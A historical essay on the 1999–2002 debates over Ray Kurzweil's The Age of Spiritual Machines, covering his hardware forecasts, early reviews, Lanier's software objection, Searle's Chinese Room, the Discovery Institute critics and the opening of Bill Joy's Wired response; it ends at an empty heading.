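# How Ray Kurzweil's The Age of Spiritual Machines Was Debated, 1999–2002

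## What the book claimed and how its first readers took it

Viking published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book about the future of computers and the people who build them, on 1 January 1999. Its author, Ray Kurzweil, is an American inventor who had founded companies that made reading machines for blind people, music synthesizers and speech recognition software. He had also made forecasts in an earlier book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, and by 1999 some reviewers thought they had been fairly accurate.

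Kurzweil argued in the book that computing power grows at an accelerating rate, that machines would match human intelligence by about 2029, and that people would merge with them. Three disputes followed. In 1999 the philosopher John Searle denied that a machine could have a mind just by running a program. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy believed enough of the forecast to call for an end to some kinds of research. From 2001 Kurzweil's readers argued over "the singularity", a term they used in several senses for a predicted break in history caused by technology.

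### The argument of the book

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Engineers, for instance, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Two years later, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) restated the law at length and described a second feedback loop. As a technology gets cheaper, people put more money into it, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil sees this acceleration throughout the history of life. By his account, the first cells took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand, and the World Wide Web a few years.

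The best-known case of such growth is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected it to end by about 2020, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He did not think this mattered much, because any single technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off, at which point engineers move to another. By his count, computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and the price of a calculation had fallen throughout. Three-dimensional chips would probably come next, and after them perhaps nanotubes or optical, DNA or quantum computing. His argument depends heavily on such moves continuing, and the evidence is that four had already succeeded. That is enough to show that growth in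 computing need not stop when Moore's law does, but four cases are a small sample from which to draw a law.

Kurzweil estimated how much computing a mind needs by multiplying 100 billion neurons (10^11) by 1,000 connections each (10^3) and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He called the figure conservatively high and argued that an error of several orders of magnitude would move his predicted dates by only a few years.

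Kurzweil granted that raw speed does not make a machine intelligent. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how it processes information and rebuilding those processes in machines. Researchers could freeze a brain, slice it thinly and record every neuron and connection, or scan living brains as scanners improved. They would combine what they learned with existing engineering methods, such as neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells, which learn from examples) and genetic algorithms (which breed solutions by variation and selection). Kurzweil distinguished this work from uploading, which means copying the detailed pattern of one person's brain into a computer that then runs it. Uploading is harder because it requires every detail of a particular brain, while a general understanding of the brain does not. He still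 expected uploading to happen, and a person's survival would then depend on making backups.

The book claims less about consciousness than its title suggests. Kurzweil reviewed several theories of how awareness arises from matter and found each insufficient alone. His prediction was about behaviour: machines would say that they were conscious and had spiritual experiences, and people would come to believe them.

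He assigned dates to these predictions in chapters on four future years. Dollar amounts in the table are in 1999 dollars. A machine passes the Turing test, which appears in three of the four rows, if a human judge conversing by text cannot tell it from a person.

| Year | Main predictions |
|---|---|
| 2009 | A supercomputer matches the computing power of one human brain. A personal computer is the size of a tablet or smaller. People speculate about the Turing test. |
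| 2019 | A $4,000 computer matches one brain. Computers are largely invisible, and most images go straight to the retina. There are many reports of machines passing the Turing test, but under lax conditions. Life expectancy is over 100. |
| 2029 | $1,000 buys the power of 1,000 brains. Computers communicate through direct neural pathways. Machines routinely pass the Turing test, though people still argue about whether they equal humans. Life expectancy is about 120. |
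| 2099 | Humans and computers have merged, and lives have no fixed length. |

### Working the hardware forecast

The hardware dates are the easiest to check, because Kurzweil later published the curve behind them. He plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, and fitted this formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

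The formula's exponent contains a second exponential, which grows 3.4-fold every century, whereas an ordinary exponential has the year itself in the exponent. The curve therefore bends upward even on a logarithmic chart. The formula gives 10^−5 calculations a second for 1900, or one every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in the early 2020s.

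The formula reaches the brain estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second when its whole exponent equals 16.3. For that, 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) has to equal 27.3/6, or 4.55, which happens late in 2023. The book had said "around 2020" for a $1,000 computer, but by the formula, $1,000 in 2020 buys only about 1.1 × 10^15 calculations per second, an eighteenth of the brain estimate. That the discrepancy is only three years shows how little the dates depend on the brain estimate once the curve is this steep. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil halved the estimate to 10^16 and still gave 2023. Halving it removes one doubling, which brings the date forward by about 11 months.

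The dates depend heavily on the growth rate, though, and Kurzweil's forecast of it was too high. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compared his prediction of a brain-equivalent computer for $4,000 (about $6,000 in 2019 money) with an Apple iMac Pro. A version costing more than $10,000 could do about 11 trillion operations per second, over a thousand times less than the predicted 2 × 10^16. The later formula gives a lower figure for 2019 than the book did, about 5.5 × 10^14 per $1,000, but the iMac fell short of that too, by a factor of several hundred. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because an all-in-one desktop is not the cheapest way to buy computing power. Kurzweil had also assumed that future machines would do the simple sums of a neural network, which he thought at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations. Even so, a thousandfold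 shortfall is ten doublings, which puts the hardware about a decade behind the forecast at the one doubling a year he observed around 2000.

### The first reviews

The first reviewers raised few objections to Kurzweil's predictions about hardware. In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (Casti, 1999), the mathematician John Casti reviewed the book for *Nature* together with *Robot*, a similar book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and recommended both. He stated the law of accelerating returns and added that "all empirical evidence currently available supports it completely". He wrote that if one accepts the law, humans will soon be replaced as the leading intellectual force on Earth.

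That verdict is generous, and it conflates a measured fact with forecasts. The price of calculation had been falling. The claims that it would keep falling after Moore's law ended, and that machines would therefore replace people, were forecasts, and the second depended on software that nobody had written. Casti's description of Moore's law, as a halving of chip area every 12 months, also differs from the usual one.

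The philosopher of mind Colin McGinn (1999) reviewed the book for the *New York Times* in *Hello, HAL*, alongside books by Moravec and Neil Gershenfeld of MIT, and thought Kurzweil's was the best of the three. The library on Kurzweil's website dates the review to 3 November 1999, which cannot be right, because Moravec (1999) complained about it in a letter to the editor dated 7 January. He gave the review's date as 3 January and its page as 11.

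McGinn praised the book but rejected its philosophy. According to Tech Monitor, he faulted all three authors for relying too much on the Turing test, which he regarded as an application of behaviourism, the doctrine that a mind is nothing more than the behaviour it produces. The objection addresses Kurzweil's weakest point, because his claim about conscious machines concerns what they will say and what people will believe, but it doesn't affect his forecast of capable machines. Moravec's letter addressed McGinn's praise for an argument by Searle against machine understanding, which Searle soon used against Kurzweil's book as well.

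Some early readers doubted the timetable too. In a joint review, Robert J. Sawyer and Dewdney wrote that Kurzweil had probably "vastly" underestimated the difficulty. Sawyer, a science-fiction writer, sided with the mathematician Roger Penrose, who holds that human thought involves something no computation can reproduce. Dewdney suspected that Kurzweil had included the conscious machine to sell the book.

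### The mailing lists, and Vinge's singularity

One group of readers, the Extropians, already knew all of these ideas. They belonged to the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, an organisation led by Max More that promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human biological limits. *An Interactive Version of the Extropians Mailing List*, a post that maps the list's archive, gives the archive's size as about 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over some eight years. The messages covered cryonics, nanotechnology, morality, politics and AI. Contributors included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Kurzweil himself.

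A smaller list, SL4, started after the book came out. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. Its leading voice was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young Extropian who wrote about superhuman AI and had announced a restricted list for "Singularitarians" in April 1999 (Yudkowsky, 1999). SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four". A former member explains in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky sorted future technologies by how far they lay beyond what a person already knew, and thought that most people could not reason clearly about anything too many levels up. SL4 was for those who wanted to discuss the most shocking level. The Extropians argued about everything, but SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one.

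On both lists "singularity" already had a meaning, which came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years, and said that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named four ways in which it might come about:

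- a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent;
- a large network that does so together with its users;
- a link between person and machine so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

However it arose, greater intelligence would then drive progress, including progress towards still greater intelligence, faster than people could follow. Vinge called this the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would fail. He insisted that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

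Vinge defined the singularity as a single event, the arrival of a mind better than ours, so a steep curve alone does not qualify. He used the hardware trend to guess a date, but he allowed that the event might never happen. If designers could not automate the growing complexity of their own work, he thought, hardware would level off and nothing would ever "wake up". He still took this possibility seriously five years later, when the Extropians spent two weeks debating his essay. In a September 1998 post, he ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. The second most likely was that there would be no singularity, because people would never get beyond present-day software engineering.

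Hanson had hoped that the debate would define the idea clearly, but he complained that many people expected some big, fast change and few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He also objected that computers had sped up enormously over the century without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists measure it. This objection bears directly on Kurzweil, who was about to publish his book. The programmer Hal Finney replied that the world might not yet have enough computing power to make a difference, and that the total computing power of computers would overtake that of human brains in a few decades.

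### Familiar ideas reach a bookshop

Finney also greeted Kurzweil's book on the list, six weeks before publication. Another member had forwarded a *Forbes* interview in which Kurzweil said that uploading would be routine by 2040. He said the copy in the machine would claim to be the original person and would remember growing up in Brooklyn and walking into a scanner. Finney (1998) noted that this sounded a lot like Moravec, whose own new book had reached him the day before. "It's amazing to see these ideas beginning to enter the mainstream," he wrote, but he said little else about it.

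In January 1999 Kurzweil gave a talk at Stacey's, a bookshop in San Francisco, and two Extropians discussed it afterwards. Linksvayer (1999) reported that Kurzweil showed his upward-bending chart and told the story of the chessboard on which the grains of rice double with each square. Kurzweil said computing was now about halfway across the board, where the quantities start to become very large. He also suggested that people would stop debating whether machines can really think, because the machines would be so convincing. When someone in the audience asked about the failure of AI, he answered that hand-written rules had disappointed and that systems which learn were the way forward. Linksvayer thought the presentation very reasonable and would recommend the book to newcomers, though he did not plan to read it himself.

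Damien Sullivan (1999) had also been there and was less comfortable with it. If computing power doubles every year, it will double some 50 more times by 2050, a 10^15-fold gain for the same money. People near him had looked amused and disbelieving. He also raised a question that nobody had put to Kurzweil, about the cost of research and chip factories, which was rising exponentially too.

Sullivan's calculation is right and, if anything, understates the gain Kurzweil predicted. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing improves by a factor of about 10^17 from 2000 to 2050. But the size of that number is a weak argument against it, since the same curve shows an improvement of more than 10^14, or about 48 doublings, between 1900 and 2000. Kurzweil needed more than another century's worth of improvement in half the time. Sullivan's point about factories is stronger. In Kurzweil's theory, growing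 expenditure helps the curve accelerate, but he didn't explain what happens when the next generation of chips costs more than anyone will pay.

### Lanier's objection: faster machines, same bad software

Both men at Stacey's were talking about hardware, as were most other people until Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, asked what software the faster machines would run. He published his essay on the website Edge. The page is dated 10 November 2000, but the excerpts on Kurzweil's site are dated September, which must be right, because Dan Fabulich (2000) was already praising the essay to the Extropians on 29 September.

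In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". The fifth was that Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. He saw no sign of this, and wrote that ten years earlier his laptop had needed an hour to index its files for searching, while his new, far faster one needed all night.

Lanier had several explanations for this. For most problems, doubling the size more than doubles the work. The parts of a machine improve at different rates, so the slowest holds up the rest, as when disks grow faster than the connections to them. Above all, software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". The larger a program gets, the more old code it contains, and the more time programmers lose to small incompatibilities. Some of his colleagues hoped that a program would one day grow powerful enough to rewrite itself.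 Lanier replied that in every known system the layers that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, can quickly become resistant to a drug but cannot quickly evolve into owls. If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", with nearly everyone employed to keep the computers running.

He did not claim to have proved that software must be like this. He thought that, if Kurzweil's scenario had any credibility at all, the most important question about the future of mankind was whether the trouble lies in human error or in the nature of software. In a postscript of November 2000, he added that Kurzweil might have picked the milestones in his exponential charts to fit the curve.

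Kurzweil (2001) replied the following July in *One Half of an Argument* that more data points made the trends clearer, and that anyone who missed old software should try using it. In 1985, a speech recognition program cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and could. He argued that software did improve exponentially, but more slowly than hardware, with programmers' productivity doubling about every six years while hardware doubled every year. He based this on his own experience that three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years before. That is very roughly a twelvefold gain, or a doubling every six or seven years.

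The figure supports Lanier's argument more than Kurzweil's. If productivity doubled every six years, it would rise less than thirtyfold between 2001 and 2030, while hardware on Kurzweil's curve would improve roughly 600 million-fold. If programmers had to write human-level AI (a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability) in the ordinary way, cheap hardware would not bring it much closer.

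Kurzweil's main answer was that nobody would write the software for an intelligent machine in the ordinary way. He complained that Lanier had ignored his central thesis, which was that such software would come from reverse engineering the brain. The engineer Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen brain regions that process sound, and his software could pick out one speaker against background noise. Several hundred regions remained, and Kurzweil thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for modelling them all. He also argued that the resulting software need not be brittle. He estimated that the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. The brain's wiring holds about a million times more, so he reasoned that most of it must come from self-organisation and experience. A machine could likewise start from a fairly small design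 and learn the rest.

Kurzweil's argument does answer the objection about brittleness, because a system that learns need not accumulate layers of hand-written code. It gives weaker support to his timetable, since a short design may still be very hard to find, and a dozen brain regions, all involved in hearing, were a narrow basis for extrapolating to the whole brain. In his reply, Kurzweil did give separate dates for the hardware, by 2020, and the software, around 2030. In a talk that Edge published as *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was the controversial part.

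### How the predictions scored

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine volunteers grade the book's 172 predictions for 2009. Of their verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false". A second group was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil had given himself 102 out of 108 by one count and 127 out of 147 by another. Armstrong judged him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book as one of five case studies. The predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of them in 2020, about half of the verdicts were "false" rather than "weakly false", and the five predictions that every grader rejected all concerned virtual reality and lifelike telepresence.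 These percentages are hard to interpret without a rival forecaster for comparison, and many of the predictions are likely to be right or wrong together. But in 2020 a reader commenting on Armstrong's first exercise noticed a pattern that neither Lanier nor Kurzweil had expected. Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, and his forecasts about software had held up much better.

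## Could a computer have a mind? Searle, Denton and Dembski against Kurzweil

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999. In the review, *I Married a Computer*, he accepted for the sake of argument all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power, but argued that such progress has no bearing on whether a machine can be conscious.

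Searle had spent about twenty years attacking what he called strong AI, the thesis that running the right program is by itself enough to have a mind. Kurzweil uses the same term for human-level AI. The two ideas differ because a machine might do everything a person can do and still have no inner life, the possibility that concerned Searle.

### The Chinese Room, chess and pizza

Searle's case rests on a thought experiment he first published in 1980. He imagines being locked in a room with a program for answering questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. People outside pass in Chinese symbols, and he follows the program's instructions to pass other symbols back. If the program is good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either, or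 at least not just because it runs the program.

The argument behind the story is that a program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form (syntax), while understanding a language is knowing what its symbols mean (semantics). Syntax alone does not supply semantics, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding.

Searle added a chess version for the review because Kurzweil had discussed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. It followed the possible moves and countermoves to about twelve levels, scored the final positions on some 8,000 factors, and worked backwards to the move with the best score. In Searle's "Chess Room", a man who has never heard of chess does this kind of work by following a rule book. He wins without knowing that he was playing a game. Searle thought Kasparov's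 real opponent had been a team of engineers.

Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a process with its duplication. A perfect computer model of the stomach would not digest a pizza, and in Searle's view a perfect computer model of the brain would not be conscious either. He argued that using neural networks instead of ordinary programs doesn't help, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

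Searle thought this rested on a deeper confusion between intrinsic and observer-relative features of the world. The chemistry of a dollar bill is intrinsic, but the bill is money only because people treat it as money. He argued that computation is observer-relative too. Intrinsically, a pocket calculator is a circuit whose voltages change very fast, and it adds two and two only because people read the voltages as numbers. It is "more intelligent" than its owner only in the sense that its results are useful to the owner. If Searle is right, computation cannot produce minds, because a mind would already have to be there to interpret the voltages.

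That last step is open to question. People choose what the voltages stand for, but their choice does not affect which state of the circuit leads to which. This causal organisation is as intrinsic to the machine as chemistry is to paper, so someone who thinks minds depend on organisation can appeal to it rather than to the interpretation.

### Kurzweil's letter and Searle's answer

The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Kurzweil on 20 May 1999, with Searle's answer. Kurzweil objected that the man in the room is only the central processing unit, a small part of a larger system. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make.

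Searle replied that the man does not understand Chinese because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and that neither does the whole system. But they disagreed about whether the whole system has a way, and the man's ignorance does not settle that. Searle had tried to address this in his 1980 paper by having the man memorise the entire program, so that no part of the system lies outside him. The man still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of Kurzweil's position can answer that he would then be running a second mind whose understanding he does not share, which sounds absurd but is hard to rule out.

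Hans Moravec, whose own book had been paired with Kurzweil's by reviewers, made a similar reply. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999), he estimated that a person would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work to produce each second of intelligent conversation. Using Kurzweil's figure for the brain, at one calculation a second, it would take over 600 million years. Moravec located the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols across the vast amount of paper this work would require. He also explained intrinsic experience by arguing that a system that can attribute beliefs and feelings to others can attribute them to itself, without an outside observer. Searle's answer to Kurzweil about scale applies here too. He had never supposed that a man could really carry out the program, and he held that combining meaningless steps, even billions of them, does not create meaning.

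Kurzweil had two further replies to the Chinese Room. The first was that the story contradicts itself, because a competent questioner would soon expose anything that did not understand Chinese. This confuses performance with understanding, which Searle wanted to keep separate. He stipulates that the answers are perfect and asks whether there is any understanding behind them. The second reply is better. A post to the Extropians in July 2001 reproduced a passage in which Kurzweil took Searle's description of a computer shuffling meaningless symbols and replaced the symbols with "neurotransmitter concentrations". The brain then seems to understand nothing either. Searle can reply that everyone knows from their own case that brains produce consciousness, whatever their individual parts look like. But that concedes that a thing can understand even if none of its parts do, so the lack of understanding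 in a computer's parts does not show that the computer can't understand.

Kurzweil replied to the pizza example that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. He said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent" re-creation of the brain's causal powers, not a simulation or a copy of the brain, and that implants already did this for some people with deafness or Parkinson's disease. Searle thought the phrase "functionally equivalent" was unclear until one said which function was meant. A pocket calculator, he argued, is functionally equivalent to a person in producing answers to sums, but it doesn't produce the conscious thoughts that go with working them out. If the function is outward behaviour, a machine could therefore be equivalent to a brain without being conscious. Searle seems to me right about this to the extent that Kurzweil never named the function.

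An artificial stomach is a good answer to the pizza only because everyone agrees on what a stomach is for.

Each man also attacked a position that the other did not hold. Kurzweil wrote that for Searle nothing can be conscious unless it squirts neurotransmitters, but Searle had allowed in his review that engineers might build a conscious artefact from some other chemistry, provided it had the brain's power to cause consciousness. He compared this to building an artificial heart, which starts with finding out how the natural one works. Searle, in turn, read the book as an argument that computing power would produce conscious machines. Kurzweil answered that computing power was necessary but not sufficient, and that reverse engineering the brain would supply the rest. Searle had noted in his review that Kurzweil "does not claim to know that machines will be conscious", yet in his answer he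 listed "overwhelming evidence" of machine consciousness among the book's promises.

These misreadings aside, Searle and Kurzweil were closer than they sounded. Both thought that people should study the brain and build something with its causal powers. They disagreed over whether a program could have those powers. Searle's conclusion on this point was weaker than his tone. He argued that computation does not *guarantee* consciousness, and he admitted that he could not prove that a computer, or even his chair, was unconscious. He dismissed both possibilities on neurobiological grounds, but he also wrote that we have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness, which makes it hard to be so sure that a computer lacks the mechanism.

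Searle had granted in advance whatever a machine might achieve, so neither its successes nor its failures could count as evidence for or against his argument. Whether a computer can have a mind still matters in practice for uploading. If Searle is right, a person who gives up a living brain for a copy in a computer may die, even though the program keeps producing statements that the move went well.

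### A book from the Discovery Institute

The argument with Searle became part of a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI*, which Discovery Institute Press published in June 2002. Kurzweil had announced the book the year before in his reply to Lanier on Edge, where he complained that Lanier, like Searle, "just assumes his conclusion". Jay Richards, a philosopher and theologian at the Discovery Institute in Seattle, edited the book. Kurzweil wrote an opening essay and replied to each of four critics: Searle, the biologist Michael Denton, the zoologist Thomas Ray and the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski.

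The Discovery Institute promotes intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than undirected natural processes do. It took an interest in Kurzweil because someone who argues that intelligence had to come before life cannot easily accept that intelligence is something suitably arranged matter does. Kurzweil believed that undirected evolution had produced the human mind and that engineers would soon produce other minds by similar methods. If they succeeded, the case for an intelligence beyond matter would be weaker.

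Unlike Searle, the other three critics made claims about what machines would be able to do, and experience can count for or against those.

Denton argued that organisms and machines differ in how their parts relate to the whole. Engineers build a machine from parts that already exist and stay much the same when removed. In an organism, the parts shape one another. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular form, and each amino acid's position depends on the pull of the others. Denton saw this mutual dependence at every level of life, and he doubted that anything built from independent parts could match the abilities of living things, including those of the human mind.

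Kurzweil replied that Denton had described the machines of the day accurately but had mistaken their limits for the limits of all machines. Engineers could borrow the organic principles, he said, and had begun to do so with neural networks and genetic algorithms. Kurzweil has the stronger argument. Training adjusts a neural network's connections together, and what each contributes depends on the rest, even though the network runs on a chip made of standard components. The interdependence Denton describes can therefore exist in the processing without existing in the hardware. Denton's point holds better for growth and self-repair, which no chip is capable of, but Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence doesn't depend on those.

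Thomas Ray, who worked on digital evolution at the University of Oklahoma, had no objection to intelligent machines, but in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* he objected to making them by copying people. He compared putting human minds into computers to the mistake of early film-makers, who pointed a camera at a stage because they did not yet know what cinema could do. The brain is a chemical organ, which signals with hormones and diffusing gases as well as across synapses. A metal copy would have different physical properties and so, he argued, could not work in the same way. He thought any intelligence native to computers would be alien to ours. To illustrate this, he imagined robots who had never seen organic life trying to build a computer from a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water. He thought they might come up with molecular switches but never neurons.

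Kurzweil replied, as he had to Searle, that a machine has to reproduce the brain's processing of information and can do so without reproducing its molecules. This answers the point about serotonin, but it assumes that researchers can tell which details matter for the processing, and Ray had found Kurzweil inconsistent on that. In one passage of the book, Kurzweil writes that engineers need only copy the brain "connection by connection", without understanding all of it, but in another he writes that they must understand its main mechanisms first.

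Ray also doubted the timetable, for reasons close to Lanier's. He accepted that computers would someday reach the brain's raw power, but argued that the organisation of software does not improve with Moore's law. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could manage billions. He preferred to let programs evolve in reserves on the internet, using spare computing time, and to see what emerged. He acknowledged that the creatures evolved so far had at most several thousand bits of genetic information, and that nobody knew whether digital evolution would ever approach the organic kind.

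### Dembski on machines and the spirit

Dembski's chapter in the book, "Kurzweil's Impoverished Spirituality", was a shortened version of *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999), his essay for the religious magazine *First Things*. He argued there that a machine could have at best an impoverished spirituality, and that people are not machines in any case. Dembski later recalled in Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021) that he had once moderated a discussion with Kurzweil.

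Dembski defines a machine as a system of physical parts whose motions and changes account for everything about it. Replacing a part with a physically identical one does not change the machine, so a perfect replica is as good as the original, and the machine's past makes no difference to what it is. Dembski imagines an axe murderer who has a cerebral accident just before death that puts his brain in the same state as Mother Teresa's when she was at her most charitable. If people are machines, it is hard to say whether he is now a saint. In the Christian tradition, a person becomes holy through long perseverance and divine grace, which an adjustment to the brain cannot replace.

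Dembski's conclusion about history doesn't follow from his example. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically the same as a real one but is still a forgery because of where it came from. The past of a purely physical thing can therefore matter, and a materialist can say the same about the murderer's guilt. Dembski also argues that God could not make himself known to a machine, because anything God acts on is no longer fully described by its physical parts and so is no longer a machine. This is true by his definition of a machine. It gives believers a reason not to call people machines in his sense, but it gives nobody else a reason to think that people are more than their bodies.

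As evidence against materialism, Dembski cited the case of a mathematics student with an IQ of 126. The neurologist John Lorber found that the student's brain tissue was about a millimetre thick, where 4.5 centimetres is normal. The case suggests that brains are remarkably adaptable, but not that the student could have managed without the remaining tissue.

Dembski's objection to AI itself was about what computers can do. In his example, a man asks a bartender for a glass of water, the bartender pulls out a gun and shouts at him to leave, and the man says thank you and goes. Dembski thought people see at once that the man had hiccups and that the fright cured them, while computers "haven't a clue". He called the difficulty of finding the right frame of reference the frame problem. (In AI research, the term originally referred to the narrower problem of how a program can tell what an action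 leaves unchanged.) To the reply that programmers would solve it in time, he answered that materialists were always making such promises, and that AI researchers had given no good reason to expect this one to be kept.

Kurzweil replied in print that we never touch matter directly and experience only the patterns underlying things, and that a mind consists of patterns. He added that if Dembski's "extra-material stuff" really existed, he would like to know where he could get some.

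Dembski answered in July 2002 with *The Primacy of the First Person*. He wrote that the "I" who wanted some of the stuff was itself the stuff in question. He objected that Kurzweil spoke of patterns that *we* experience, although on Kurzweil's own theory "we" are patterns too. That would leave only patterns interpreting other patterns, with no person for whom they mean anything. Dembski compared the brain to a book, which informs only when somebody reads it. He added that matching every brain state to a computer state would not show that brains and computers have the same powers, just as a dictionary matching spoken words to written ones does not explain how either kind carries meaning.

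Dembski made the same point about interpretation as Searle but drew a different conclusion. Searle thought that the brain, a biological machine, somehow does the interpreting. Dembski assigned the job to something outside the brain, so he needs to explain how that thing understands what it reads. If its own thoughts also need a reader, the same question arises about that reader. If they don't, then something can understand without being read, and he has not shown why a brain could not do so. He accepted that material systems can have unexpected properties that no part-by-part analysis captures, citing Denton's proteins, so he could not base his case on wholeness alone.

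In his rejoinder, Dembski also tied the dispute to intelligent design. Kurzweil relied on natural selection as proof that a blind process can produce minds, and on genetic algorithms as the engineering version of that process. Dembski rejected the proof and argued that a genetic algorithm succeeds only when an intelligent programmer has chosen a suitable measure of success. The second claim holds even if the first is wrong, and it is a fair warning to anyone who expects evolution in a computer to design things unaided. He added that evolutionary computation and neural networks had not overcome the frame problem, grasped language no better than a three-year-old, and had not written a prelude to match Chopin's. He said he would be "terribly disappointed" if Kurzweil's programme worked, but that he was not worried about it.

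Today's language models can explain stories like the one about the hiccups, and they use language far better than a three-year-old. This is strong evidence against Dembski's doubts about how well computers could perform, but it doesn't affect his argument about the first person or Searle's argument about meaning.

### The online debate of July 2002

On 19 July 2002 the International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design, a group sympathetic to intelligent design, brought Kurzweil, Richards and Dembski together online to take questions from the public. In the transcript, ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), one participant asked whether the frame problem called for a fundamental change in software. Kurzweil mistook this for a question about "frames", Marvin Minsky's way of organising knowledge, but his answer was still relevant. As at Stacey's, he gave up on hand-written rules,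 and he said that software had to move towards pattern recognition. He argued that neurons are too slow to work through long chains of rules in real time, but that about 100 trillion connections work at once. A child, for example, learns to catch a ball by practice, without solving any equations.

Richards wanted to talk about free will instead of consciousness. He argued that people experience their own free choices directly, so they should be more certain of them than of any theory that rules them out, and he could not see how a machine governed by algorithms could choose freely. A participant called Sulu replied that human beings may be just as determined, only too complex for anyone to predict. Kurzweil added that even a determined process can be impossible to predict by any shortcut. This separates determinism from predictability, which people often confuse, but it doesn't answer Richards,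 since an unpredictable algorithm is still an algorithm. Richards's argument is also weak, because people can be certain that they feel free without knowing whether earlier causes fixed their choices.

Another participant, Brandon Watson, stated Kurzweil's argument about consciousness more clearly than Kurzweil had. In Watson's summary, there is no objective test for consciousness, and people credit one another with it by analogy with themselves. Engineers can build machines with the same outward signs, so the reasons for calling a machine conscious will be as good as the reasons for calling anything else conscious. Kurzweil accepted the summary and supported it with a slippery-slope argument. He said that nobody thinks a person with a cochlear implant is less than human, and he saw no clear line between replacing a few circuits and replacing them all.

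Searle had already rejected the inference from behaviour to consciousness. Other people have brains like ours as well as similar behaviour, and if we know that a machine was built to produce that behaviour, we have less reason to infer consciousness from it. The slippery-slope argument does not restore the inference, because a person whose hearing is restored by an implant still has the rest of the brain to experience the sound. In the same debate Kurzweil called consciousness perhaps the most important question there is, and denied that it was an illusion. He also said that people would come to accept machines as conscious and responsible for their choices, but called this "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one". Surveys could one day test whether people accept machines as conscious, but not whether those people are right.

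## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the replies

The second dispute began in the autumn of 1998, when Searle was sitting in a hotel bar at the Telecosm technology conference with Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil came over, and he and Searle resumed an argument from a panel that Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear an inventor he respected describe them as a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book. After reading it, Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

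Joy answered in *Wired* in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, since he had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix and had worked on Java. He accepted Kurzweil's technical forecast but drew the opposite moral from it. Searle's objection did little to reassure him, because a robot with no inner life could displace people just as well as a conscious one.

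### The Unabomber's passage

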